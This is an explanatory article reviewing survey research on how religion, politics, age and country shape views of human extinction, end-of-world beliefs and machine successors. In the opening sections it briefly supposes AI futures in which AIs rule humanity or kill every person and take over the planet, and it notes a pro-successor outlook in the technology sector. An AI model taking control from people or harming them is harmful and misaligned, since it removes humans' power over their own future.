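# How attitudes toward human extinction and machine successors vary with culture, religion and politics

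## Extinction, replacement and the questions surveys ask

Human extinction is the death of all human beings. A machine successor is an AI, or a population of AIs, that takes humanity's place after humans die out or lose their leading role. Pollsters and psychologists now ask ordinary people about both, and the answers vary with religion, politics, age and country.

For most of Western history, almost nobody thought such questions worth asking. The philosopher Émile Torres gives two reasons in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025). Until the early 1800s, most educated people believed in the Great Chain of Being, the idea that nature's complete series of creatures reflected God's perfection, so no kind of creature could ever disappear. Most people also held a Christian view that the world would end but humanity would not, because believers would pass into eternal life.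 Extinction became thinkable in the West only as both beliefs weakened.

The idea that machines should inherit the world has found supporters more recently. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes it as gradually gaining momentum. Torres writes that many people in the technology sector expect humanity's future to be digital rather than biological. Torres strongly opposes that outlook and doesn't give a count of the people who hold it.

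### Three futures

In extinction with no heir, everyone dies, perhaps from a pandemic, and nothing takes over. In extinction with an AI heir, everyone also dies, but AIs that may or may not have experiences carry on afterwards. Under AI rule, people go on living while AIs make the decisions that shape the world. The last two futures both include a machine successor, but only extinction with an AI heir involves any deaths.

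Some philosophers define humanity to include more than *Homo sapiens*. Nick Bostrom has defined it as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count as human any descendants with a moral status comparable to ours, biological or not. In a second article, *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), Torres argues that if an AI killed every living person and took over the planet, humanity would still exist by Bostrom's definition, and no human extinction would have happened. Two people can therefore agree that humanity must not go extinct while one wants to protect *Homo sapiens* and the other is working to replace it. Torres thinks most people have the species in mind when they hear "human extinction", and poll respondents who get no definition probably do too.

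Survey writers sometimes deliberately combine the three futures in one question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Depending on the version of the question, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability above 10%. These figures don't show how many respondents were thinking of extinction and how many of a world in which people survive without power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used the same wording with an audience at Harvard University, so its results have the same ambiguity.

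### Four questions

Talk about the end of humanity tends to mix up four questions: whether it will happen, whether people worry about it, whether it would be morally bad, and whether it would be less bad if AIs outlived us than if nothing did. Researchers often use "perceived risk" for both likelihood and worry, which helps to blur the two. Accepting a machine successor means judging that a future held by machines would be good or at least tolerable, so a person can expect such a future without accepting it.

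In discussing whether extinction would be bad, Torres separates Going Extinct, the process in which people die, from Being Extinct, the state of affairs afterwards. Nearly everyone agrees that a violent end would be bad because of the suffering and the lives cut short. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only if the process is bad, so nothing bad would have happened if everyone on Earth freely chose to have no children and the species gradually died out. Further-loss views hold that the absence of humans afterwards is a loss in itself. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Pro-extinctionists think a world without humans would be better than the present one, though most reject killing as a way to bring it about.

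If a survey asks only whether human extinction would be bad, people in all three camps will say yes, since they can all be thinking of the deaths. Asking whether an AI successor would make extinction less bad separates them. A successor gives no comfort to someone who objects only to the deaths, because the deaths are the same either way. It may comfort someone who mourns the unfinished work of science, which machines could continue. It offers much less to someone who would miss singing, intimate friendship and warm family celebrations, which the philosopher Samuel Scheffler lists among the losses.

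Ruth, an invented respondent, shows how poorly any one of the four answers can predict the others. She is a devout believer who expects God to end the world within her lifetime and looks forward to it. She says human life on Earth will very likely end soon, but this doesn't worry her, and she doesn't think it would be bad, since the faithful will be with God. She doesn't think an AI heir would improve matters, because nothing would be lost, and she may find the idea of machines inheriting God's creation offensive. Her answer about likelihood would match that of an AI researcher who is very worried about extinction, while her answer about worry would match that of someone who thinks extinction is impossible.

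Ruth's expectation is not unusual. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that nearly a third of 1,409 Americans in a national sample believed the world would end in their lifetime. The scale used in the study separately measures beliefs about how soon the end will come, who will cause it and whether it will be good. It is less clear that Ruth means extinction. Matthew Billet, the psychologist who led the study, told DW that some people use "the end of the world" to mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or its transformation, sometimes into a utopia.

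People's answers about likelihood and worry differ in polls that measure both. In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 adult US citizens about nine possible causes of human extinction. The table covers six of them and gives the share of respondents who called each cause at least somewhat likely to end humanity and the share who were at least somewhat concerned about it.

| Cause | Likely | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
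| Nuclear weapons | 70% | 66% |
| World war | 67% | 66% |
| An act of God | 62% | 42% |
| AI | 44% | 46% |
| Global inability to have children | 36% | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

For most of these causes, the two figures are within five points of each other. For an act of God, they are twenty points apart, as we would expect if the sample included many people like Ruth. The totals cannot prove that it did, though. Some people may be unconcerned about an act of God because they think it is far off or because worrying about it seems useless.

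### A poll from June 2026

The American online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026, and reported the results in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). Of these voters, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI.

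If 27% expect AI to cause human extinction and 25% expect it without ranking AI among their top two political issues, only about 2% do both. So roughly one in fourteen of the people who expect extinction rank AI in the top two, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. Rounding makes both fractions rough, but people who think AI will probably kill everyone seem hardly more inclined than other people to treat it as a leading political issue.

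The headline's "don't care" overstates the result, because a list of two top issues measures priority. A voter can be frightened of AI and still put the cost of living and health care first. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. Timing may also matter. In the 2023 YouGov poll, 18% of Americans thought humanity at least somewhat likely to end within ten years and 51% within a thousand, so many people who call extinction likely may be thinking of the distant future.

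*Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and people said it would have to be around 30% before preventing it should be society's highest priority. This explains why someone at 5% ranks other problems higher, but not why the 27% in The Argument's poll who answered "likely" do the same, since they presumably put the chance above 30% if they use the word in its ordinary sense. Either many of them use it loosely, or the priority people give extinction when a researcher asks them to reflect has little to do with the issues they name to a pollster.

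The Argument's 27% also doesn't show that fear has fallen since YouGov found 44% in 2023. YouGov counted everyone who answered at least "somewhat likely", and it sampled adult citizens, while The Argument sampled registered voters.

### Measuring religion and politics

Researchers measure religiosity, or how religious a person is, in several ways that can disagree. They ask which religion people belong to (affiliation), how often they go to services (attendance), what they believe about God or scripture, and how important religion is in their lives. Someone who was baptised a Catholic but has not been to Mass for thirty years is religious by affiliation but barely so by attendance. Affiliation is easy to ask about and appears in many polls, but it groups that lapsed Catholic with people who go to Mass every day. A poll could therefore find that Catholics are no more worried about AI than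 atheists even if devout Catholics differ from atheists.

Political ideology is a person's position on a scale from liberal to conservative, or from left to right, and respondents usually place themselves. It is distinct from party, since some Democrats call themselves conservative. Marquette Law School's *Supreme Court Poll* (2026) uses the usual American format of five steps from very conservative to very liberal. The July 2026 poll had 417 moderates but only 145 respondents who called themselves very conservative and 118 who called themselves very liberal. Even in a perfect random sample, a percentage from 118 people has a margin of error of about nine points either way, and a gap between the two end groups would have to exceed about twelve points to rule out chance. Pollsters often combine the five steps into three for this reason, which reduces the margin of error but hides how people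 at the ends of the scale differ from more moderate liberals and conservatives.

### Who ends up in the sample

A probability sample draws names at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as a file of postal addresses. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys, typically for small rewards, and the pollster picks or weights them to resemble the population. YouGov's 2023 poll used such a panel. A self-selected sample consists of people who chose to take part, like the audience at the Harvard event, and is weak evidence of what anyone else thinks. The Argument uses a mixture of methods. According to *How our surveys work*, the firm Verasight finds respondents through random text messages, online targeting and random addresses, and the magazine weights the answers to match the electorate.

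Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three opt-in samples and three probability-based panels with 28 government benchmarks in 2021. The average error was 5.8 percentage points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the probability panels. Among adults under 30, the opt-in error rose to 11.2 points. Much of the opt-in error seemed to come from "bogus respondents", who make little effort and tend to answer "yes" to everything. On the opt-in samples, 8% of respondents said "yes" to at least ten of sixteen unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the probability panels. Such people cannot volunteer for a randomly selected panel, as Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* points out, whereas open panels pay them to keep taking surveys.

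Respondents who habitually answer yes distort survey results most when few people sincerely hold the view being measured. Good Authority, a political science site, describes an opt-in poll that appeared to find Holocaust denial among a substantial share of young Americans, until a probability sample found very little of it. Questions about extinction can have the same problem. In YouGov's 2023 survey, one in ten respondents said they were concerned about all nine causes, including alien invasion, and some of them may have been answering without considering the questions.

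Weighting can make a sample's share of Catholics or conservatives match the country's, but the sample may still misstate the link between being conservative and fearing AI. The polling firm Langer Research (2026) cites six studies in which associations between variables sometimes differed between opt-in and probability samples. Translation and local habits in answering surveys can also affect comparisons across countries.

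### What most surveys ask

Most existing data measure worry, usually about AI in general. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. Of these, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally both. Someone can be more concerned than excited because of job losses or faked videos without ever having thought about extinction. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of studies of public attitudes, found that the main concerns were job losses, privacy and loss of control. Fewer polls measure worry about human survival. In another YouGov survey, 41% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that some technology would end the human race.

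Fewer surveys ask for forecasts, and fewer still ask for moral judgements. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers both. Its 1,100 participants rated statements about AI's next ten years, saying separately how far they expected each one and how good or bad it would be. On average they leaned towards expecting AI that humans can no longer control (18.1% on a scale where negative numbers mean they did not expect it) and judged it clearly bad (−45.8%). They leaned against expecting AI to make political decisions (−17.0%) and disliked that prospect slightly more (−50.2%). Both statements describe something close to AI rule, with humans still alive.

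ORI's *The End of the World* calls the scientific literature on extinction itself "scanty". It outlines a project, funded by the National Science Foundation until April 2028, that will include nationally representative surveys in the United States. The project allows for the possibility that some people are indifferent to extinction or even positive about it.

The heir question has received the least attention. The closest thing to a national poll on it was conducted for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The institute showed 1,004 likely American voters pairs of opposing statements about where AI should go, and large majorities preferred humans to stay in control. The size of those majorities deserves some caution because the institute wrote both statements in each pair. Voters were also choosing between keeping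 human control and losing it. Someone who wants people to stay in charge might still prefer a planet of thinking machines to an empty one if asked to suppose that everyone was already dead.

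## How people in different countries judge human extinction

Most people say that human extinction would be bad when asked directly. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), 78% of 183 Americans said so. On seven-point scales, the same people felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent extinction (6.0 on average) and leaned towards funding that work ahead of education, health care and social security (5.4). A comparison devised by the British philosopher Derek Parfit helps show whether people object more to the deaths or to the lost future.

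### Parfit's three outcomes

Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost anyone would rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit asked whether the difference between the first and second outcomes is greater than the difference between the second and third. The first difference involves far more deaths, but he thought the second was greater because survivors could recover and rebuild, whereas extinction ends the human future for good. He expected most people to disagree.

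Schubert and colleagues tested this on about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. They replaced "peace", which has pleasant associations, with "no catastrophe", left the kind of catastrophe open, and lowered 99% to 80% so that recovery would seem more plausible. In a world of eight billion people, the smaller catastrophe would kill 6.4 billion and the larger one a further 1.6 billion. Anyone who thinks the step from 80% to 100% is worse than the step from zero to 80% must therefore believe that losing humanity's future outweighs a difference of 4.8 billion deaths. The researchers described these people as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

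The researchers randomly assigned members of the public to one of five versions. The first was the plain comparison, and the second replaced humans with zebras. In the third, the catastrophe left 80% or 100% of people unable to have children but killed nobody. The fourth included a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In the fifth, utopian version, humanity would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression if it survived. Oxford students saw only the plain and utopian versions. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among participants who ranked no catastrophe best and the 100% outcome worst.

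| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Parfit was right about how most people judge extinction. Schubert and colleagues attribute the low figures for the plain version to people thinking of the victims and forgetting the long term. The zebra version supports the point about victims, since people presumably feel less for dying zebras and so attend more to the loss of the species. The reminder supports the point about the long term, although participants could also take it as a hint about the answer the researchers have in mind. The utopian version changes the facts as well as the emphasis. Participants in the first American study expected the future to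 be only about as good as the present, so the 67% and 77% are judgments about losing a future that few of them expect.

Someone who picks the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead may still care a lot about humanity's survival, but not enough to outweigh billions of extra deaths. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues tested for that concern using a question that didn't involve a catastrophe. Participants preferred a long future with a small population, such as one million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a shorter one. The researchers take this as a sign that people value humanity's continued existence in addition to the welfare of the people in it.

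The British share was higher than the American share in all five versions. In the plain version the gap was under five points and could easily be chance. In the sterilisation version it was 18 points, too large to put down to chance with 208 British and 153 American answers. That version is also the closest to an extinction without deaths, where a person's view of the lost future should matter most. The British may care more about that loss. But 35% of the British sample were women, compared with 49% of the American sample, and the researchers ran the American study to check the British results, not to compare the countries.

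A far bigger gap separates the public from people who work on existential risk. Schubert and colleagues also recruited 71 people who named reducing that risk as their most important cause. Of the 28 who compared the two steps in the plain version, 24 judged extinction uniquely bad.

### Americans and Chinese

The medians of 5% and 30% in the previous section come from an earlier version of *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026). Four of the paper's five studies used American participants. In the other, 143 people in China answered some of the same questions in Mandarin in February 2023. The American figures below come from the matching study of 185 people in July 2022.

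| Answer | Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction would be bad | 68.6% | 69.9% |
| Neither good nor bad | 24.9% | 21.0% |
| Good | 6.5% | 9.1% |
| Median estimate of its chance | 5% | 15% |
| Put the chance at 1% or more | 73.5% | 75.5% |
| Median chance needed to make prevention the top priority | 30% | 40% |
| Own estimate falls short of that threshold | 71.4% | 64.3% |

The researchers had expected lower estimates from China because people in collectivist societies may worry less about technology and feel more hopeful about the future. Instead, the Chinese median was three times the American one, though the overall difference was not statistically significant. The wording should, if anything, have lowered the Chinese figure, since Americans estimated the chance of extinction in the next 100 years, while Chinese participants estimated it for "this century", which had about 77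 years left.

Only the threshold question allows a comparison of how much priority the two countries give to preventing extinction. Americans also answered more direct questions about priority, and their answers depended heavily on the format. Asked about a single statement, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When a separate group of 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Individual rankings of extinction varied more than random rankings would have, so many participants must have put it near the top and many others near the bottom.

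Two experiments help explain why people who think extinction is likely rarely treat it as a leading issue. In one, half of 1,000 Americans first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million. The median chance of extinction they required before it should become the top priority fell from 20% to 9.5%, but they were no more willing than the other half to put extinction ahead of health care or education. In the other, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value (multiplying the chance of an outcome by how good or bad it is) changed neither the threshold nor the priorities. Americans' priorities therefore don't seem to depend much on the probabilities they give. The researchers ran both experiments only in the United States, so it is unknown whether the same is true in China.

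The article doesn't break these answers down by religion, politics, age or gender. The Chinese questionnaire left out political affiliation altogether, as sensitive information.

### Four Western countries

Randle and Eckersley (2015), in *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*, studied expectations rather than moral judgements. In early 2013 they surveyed 2,073 adults from an online panel in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, with quotas for age, sex and region. Participants estimated the chance that "our existing way of life" would end within 100 years, and the chance that humans would be "wiped out".

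Participants also said whether they agreed with six statements about how to respond. Randle and Eckersley wrote a strong and a weak statement for each of three attitudes: activism, nihilism and fundamentalism. The strong activist statement was that we must transform our worldview and way of life to create a better future. The strong nihilist statement was that the future looks grim, so we should look after ourselves and those we love. The strong fundamentalist statement was that the world faces a final conflict between good and evil.

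| Answer | Australia | Canada | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a 50% chance that our way of life ends | 53% | 55% | 51% | 57% |
| At least a 50% chance that humans are wiped out | 24% | 23% | 19% | 30% |
| Agreed with strong activism | 75% | 81% | 81% | 75% |
| Agreed with strong nihilism | 44% | 46% | 51% | 49% |
| Agreed with strong fundamentalism | 33% | 33% | 31% | 47% |

Most of the differences between countries are only a few points. The United States differs more from the others on fundamentalism, and the gap was about as wide for the weak statement, which called for a return to traditional religious teachings, as for the strong one. Americans were also the most likely to expect extinction, perhaps because many of them had a religious end of the world in mind. Across all four countries, 58% of those who gave extinction at least an even chance agreed that a final conflict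 was under way, compared with 29% of everyone else. The two groups agreed with strong activism at almost the same rate.

Age mattered as much as nationality. Of people born between 1978 and 1993, 28% put the chance of extinction at 50% or higher, compared with 14% of those born before 1946. Women thought extinction slightly less likely than men did, and education made no significant difference.

The labels are stronger than the statements they describe. Many people who are not nihilists want to look after their families in hard times, and respondents could agree with as many statements as they liked. Only 13 of the 2,073 disagreed with all six. Randle and Eckersley suggest that those 13 saw no need for humanity to change direction. But a habit of agreeing with survey statements would also produce a low number, and this panel rewarded its members with points for finishing questionnaires.

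The estimates of likelihood are high partly because of the answer scale. Its lowest step was "no chance, almost no chance", marked as 1 in 100, so nobody could answer one in a million. The average was about 25%. In 2017, according to *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, Spencer Greenberg ran several online studies that asked about the next 50 years and got medians between 0.00001% and 1%. Medians are usually lower than averages for this kind of question, and 50 years is a shorter period, but neither seems enough to explain the gap. Estimates can vary much more with how researchers ask about extinction than with which of these four countries they ask in.

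### From two countries to the rest of the world

Americans and Chinese gave nearly the same answer on whether human extinction would be bad. This is some evidence, though not proof, that people elsewhere would agree. The two countries differ in politics, religion and how far they put the group before the individual, so if any of these strongly shaped the judgement, the answers would probably have differed.

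Samples this small, however, could have missed a moderate gap. The figures are compatible with a true Chinese share anywhere from about nine percentage points below the American share to eleven points above it. The recruits may not have been typical either. Of the 202 people Coleman and colleagues recruited in China, 59 failed the attention check, compared with 13 of 198 Americans, and those who remained were 35 years old on average. People who agree on a simple question can also disagree on a harder one, as Britons and Americans did when they gave similar answers to Parfit's plain comparison but different ones about sterilisation.

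For *Two Faces of Intergenerational Justice* (2026), Hiromitsu, Kobayashi and colleagues surveyed 3,619 people in seven countries, including India, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa, between November 2024 and January 2025. Participants rated twelve principles about what people today owe to the future on a scale of 0 to 6, where 4 means "somewhat appropriate", 5 "appropriate" and 6 "very appropriate". One principle was that people alive today must not let their own actions bring humanity and civilisation to an end.

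| Country | Duty not to end humanity | Average of all twelve principles | Difference | Rank among the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.91 | 4.77 | +0.14 | 2nd |
| France | 5.01 | 4.79 | +0.22 | 2nd |
| Japan | 4.60 | 4.35 | +0.25 | 3rd |
| China | 5.21 | 4.99 | +0.22 | 3rd |
| India | 5.13 | 5.19 | −0.06 | 9th |
| UAE | 5.25 | 5.28 | −0.03 | 7th |
| South Africa | 5.27 | 5.24 | +0.03 | 6th |

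Support for this duty was high in all seven countries, and its score varied less between countries than that of any other principle. Hiromitsu and colleagues place it in what they call a "universal core" of concern with avoiding irreversible harm. The results support that description as far as broad approval goes.

It is harder to say which country cares most. South Africans gave the duty not to end humanity the highest score and Japanese participants gave it the lowest, but the Japanese gave low scores to all twelve principles. Compared with their own average, they favoured this duty more than participants in any other country did. Indians scored it well above the Japanese but ranked it ninth. If the raw scores partly reflect national differences in how readily people agree, the ranking is the better guide. By that measure, the duty stands out in the United States, France, Japan and China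 but not in the other three countries.

Participants in India and the UAE rated the duty not to end humanity slightly below another principle, that an entity with authority over us has entrusted us with the care of nature and society. American, French, Japanese and Chinese participants rated that principle well below the duty not to end humanity. Many people would take the entity to be God, though some participants may have thought of a government. The questionnaire didn't ask about religion, so the results can't show whether believers see human survival as part of a wider duty to God.

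To examine the other personal characteristics, the researchers combined the survival duty with five related principles into a single measure. Older people scored slightly higher on it, by less than a fifth of a point for a 40-year age difference. Conservatives and women scored very slightly lower, but the evidence for both gaps is weak. Among Americans alone, ideology made no significant difference.

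The samples provide little evidence about the views of rural or older people outside the rich countries. In China, 92% of participants lived in cities, 85% had a degree and only 2 of 498 were 65 or older. Hiromitsu and colleagues controlled for age, education and urban residence, but no adjustment can establish what elderly villagers think from a sample that includes at most two of them. The UAE also poorly represents the Muslim world, since most of its residents are foreigners, many of them from India.

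The duty, as worded, covers only an end that humans cause, so a believer who expects God to end the world could fully accept it. It also mentions both humanity and civilisation, and a participant might care mainly about one. Approving of the principle also doesn't mean finding it a persuasive reason for a specific government proposal. When participants imagined the government banning a technology that would benefit people today but harm later generations, such as AI or nuclear power, only 33% picked the survival of humanity and civilisation as a persuasive reason for the ban.

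### Concern for future generations

More countries have data on concern for future generations, a related but different attitude. A person may want anyone living in 2200 to have clean water and a stable climate, yet see no loss if nobody is alive then. Someone else may badly want the species to continue but care little about how comfortable future people are.

Of the studies that name their countries, *Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations* (2025) covers the broadest set. It surveyed 2,938 people in ten countries, including Chile, Mexico, Japan, South Korea and South Africa. Participants widely favoured giving future people more legal protection than they have now. They also supported legal personhood for at least some future people, with the right to have cases brought on their behalf. In some lawmaking scenarios, participants put the interests of future people ahead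 of those of people alive today.

*How Much Do People Value Future Generations?* reports surveys in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China. Most people said they cared about future generations and would accept a lower standard of living for their sake, but not all of them supported public action to that end. Hiromitsu and colleagues found a similar gap between approving of an aim and backing a policy. This gap makes people's stated concern an uncertain guide to what they would give up to prevent extinction.

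Syropoulos, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2023) drew on data from 161,633 people in 35 countries and found that a sense of responsibility to future generations was common and mostly unrelated to demographic characteristics. It was also less strongly related to political ideology than was a sense of personal responsibility for reducing climate change. Despite the large sample, the researchers acknowledge in the published version, *Responsibility to future generations*, that their evidence covers only "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) populations. They suggest that the effects they found might be stronger in collectivist societies.

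There is still little survey data from Africa and Latin America, and the surveys described here that list their countries all leave out large Muslim-majority countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Egypt. The Institute for Futures Studies, a Swedish research institute, surveyed people in six countries, including Nigeria, Brazil and India, but it asked about ten possible institutions to represent future generations, not about whether human extinction would matter.

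## Beliefs about the end of the world

End-of-world beliefs are beliefs about when the world will end, who or what will cause it, and what will follow. Researchers have asked about them in many countries, including several large Muslim countries where nobody seems to have asked whether human extinction would be bad. It is hard to tell what respondents mean when they say the world will end.

People who talk about the end of the world may mean human extinction, collapse or transformation. In a collapse, governments, trade and power supplies fail, but survivors remain who might rebuild. In a transformation, a better order replaces the present one, as in the Christian hope that Jesus will return and rule in peace. In DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), the psychologist Matthew Billet says some people also picture a comet or solar flare destroying the Earth itself, which would cause human extinction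 unless some people lived elsewhere.

The older religious idea of the end of the world is closer to transformation. The medieval historian Matthew Gabriele points out in Nautilus' *What Doomsday Prophecies Say About Us* that "apocalypse" comes from the Greek for a revelation and did not have to mean a disaster.

### How many people expect the end

In April 2022 Pew Research Center asked 10,156 American adults whether we are living in the end times. Of these, 39% said yes and 58% said no. Although 55% thought Jesus would return to Earth someday, only 10% thought he would definitely or probably do so in their lifetime.

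| Group | Living in the end times | Jesus will return in my lifetime | The world will get worse until Jesus returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historically Black Protestant churches | 76% | 22% | 27% |
| Evangelical Protestants | 63% | 21% | 44% |
| Mainline Protestants | 35% at most | 6% | 18% |
| Catholics | 27% | 7% | 15% |

Theologians call the belief in the last column premillennialism. A person who holds it may take a war or a pandemic as a sign that Jesus will return soon. Postmillennialists think Jesus will return after humanity has reached a high point of peace and prosperity, which gives them a religious reason to improve the world. Only 3% of Americans take that view. Among people with no religious affiliation, 23% also said we are living in the end times, though presumably they don't expect Jesus to return.

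Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say yes. But members of historically Black churches, who mostly vote for Democrats, were the most likely of any group, so conservatism can't be the whole explanation.

In March 2012, the polling company Ipsos asked adults in 21 countries whether they agreed with the statement "I believe the world will come to an end during my lifetime." Ipsos' *Mayan Prophecy* (2012) also covers a popular rumour that the Mayan calendar marked that year as the end of the world. Ipsos' *One in Seven (14%) Global Citizens Believe End of the World* reports that, of 16,262 respondents, 14% agreed that the world would end in their lifetime, 10% believed the calendar rumour, and 8% said they had felt anxiety or fear because of it.

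National figures varied widely. The news report *One in seven thinks end of world is coming* says 22% of people in both Turkey and the United States expected the world to end in their lifetime, compared with 6% in France. Popular Science (2012) reports that one in five people in China expected the end in 2012, compared with 4% in Germany and Indonesia. Few Chinese people are Christian or Muslim, so a rumour can evidently spread this expectation without either religion. Romania Insider's *Poll* adds that people under 35 and people with less education or income were more likely to expect the end.

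In Islamic tradition, the Mahdi, or Guided One, will rid the world of injustice before the Day of Judgement. For *The World's Muslims* (2012), Pew Research Center asked Muslims in 23 countries whether they expected him to come in their lifetime and whether they believed in fate. The table shows results for nine of these countries. The Mahdi figures for Morocco, the Palestinian territories and Egypt come from a History News Network commentary on the survey.

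| Muslims in | Believe in fate | Expect the Mahdi in their lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 95% | 83% |
| Iraq | 93% | 72% |
| Turkey | 92% | 68% |
| Tunisia | 98% | 67% |
| Morocco | 91% | 51% |
| Palestinian territories | 94% | 46% |
| Egypt | 93% | 40% |
| Bangladesh | 74% | 29% |
| Indonesia | 95% | 23% |

Afghans and Indonesians are equally likely to believe in fate, but Afghans are more than three times as likely to expect the Mahdi soon. Believing that God has settled the future is evidently a poor guide to how soon people expect that future to arrive. Expectations also differ between branches of Islam. In Iraq, 88% of Shias and 55% of Sunnis expected to see the Mahdi, who is more central to Shia teaching.

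In Turkey, 68% of Muslims told Pew that they expected the Mahdi to come in their lifetime, but only 22% of adults told Ipsos that they expected the world to end in theirs. Nearly all Turks are at least nominally Muslim, so unless the two samples were very different, many must expect the Mahdi but not the end of the world. The 68% figure is therefore not a forecast of extinction. The two answers are compatible if the Mahdi's arrival opens a period of justice on Earth.

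*Dreaming of the End of the World* (Oxford Uehiro Centre, 2024) argues that few respondents in the Ipsos poll meant what they said, because they don't seem to have lost sleep, visited their loved ones or taken out large loans they would never have to repay. This is a good argument about people who named December 2012, but a weaker one about people who expect the end at some point in the next fifty years and have no reason to borrow heavily today, or who believe God would disapprove of taking out a loan they didn't expect to repay.

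Some believers seem sincere in expecting the world to end on a particular date. In *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) studied a group that expected the world to end on May 21, 2011. They offered members prizes payable before or after that day, reasoning that anyone certain of the date should consider a later prize worthless, whatever its size. The results suggested that the members' beliefs were sincere, and changing the size of the prizes didn't change those beliefs.

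### Five beliefs in place of one

A single question about the end can't separate a believer awaiting Jesus from an atheist who expects nuclear war. Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, built a questionnaire that can. They developed it in six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, then gave it to 1,409 Americans after publicly registering their hypotheses and planned analysis. The final version has 25 items, according to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), and covers five facets:

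- closeness, or how soon the end will come
- human causation, or whether human actions will bring it about
- divine causation, or whether God or another supernatural power will
- personal control, or how much influence the respondent has over it
- emotional valence, or whether the end will ultimately be good or bad

Billet and colleagues recruited Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people. StudyFinds reports that Muslims had the highest average score across the five facets. Of the three Christian groups, evangelicals scored highest on believing that the end is near, that it will have a divine cause and that it will be good. Nonreligious people scored lowest of all the groups on the first two beliefs. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that evangelicals and Muslims tended to see the end as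 a necessary step towards something better, while nonreligious people did not see it as good.

Nonreligious people were about as likely as everyone else to believe that humans will cause the end of the world. So many people who think God will end the world evidently also think that human conduct will help bring it about.

In Felton (2026), *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*, 28.9% of all respondents agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. The share among all Americans may be lower, because the sample was designed to compare six religious groups. It probably included a much larger share of Muslims, who scored high, than the roughly 1% in the American population. For the same reason, the difference from Ipsos's 22% in 2012 is poor evidence that the belief has spread.

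Younger people generally held stronger end-of-world beliefs than older people, but the beliefs did not weaken with age among evangelicals and may have strengthened with age among Muslims. Political orientation and socioeconomic status each accounted for less than 6% of the variation in these beliefs, and gender and ethnicity each accounted for less than 2%.

### From the end of the world to particular risks

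Billet and colleagues then randomly assigned each participant to one of five kinds of global risk: environmental (such as natural disasters and climate change), economic (such as a debt crisis), geopolitical (such as nuclear war), societal (such as a pandemic) or technological (such as AI and disinformation). Participants said how severe the risk was, how much of its harm they would tolerate, and whether they would support three extreme actions to deal with it: spending 10% of America's GDP, imposing martial law, and "completely overthrowing the current government and social order".

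| People who scored higher on | Tended to |
|---|---|
| Closeness | see the risk as more severe and support extreme action more |
| Human causation | see the risk as more severe and support extreme action more |
| Divine causation | support extreme action less |
| Personal control | tolerate more risk and support extreme action more |
| Seeing the end as good | tolerate more risk and support extreme action more |

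End-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16% of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. That is a respectable amount for a survey of attitudes, but of limited use for predicting individuals' answers. Knowing participants' end-of-world beliefs would reduce the typical error in guessing their severity ratings by only about 8%.

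The 15% isn't comparable with the figure of less than 6% for political conservatism that StudyFinds sets beside it. The smaller figure measures how well politics predicts a person's beliefs about the end of the world, not their view of a risk. A fairer test puts end-of-world beliefs and political orientation into the same model, and in that test the beliefs were still among the strongest predictors, ahead of political orientation.

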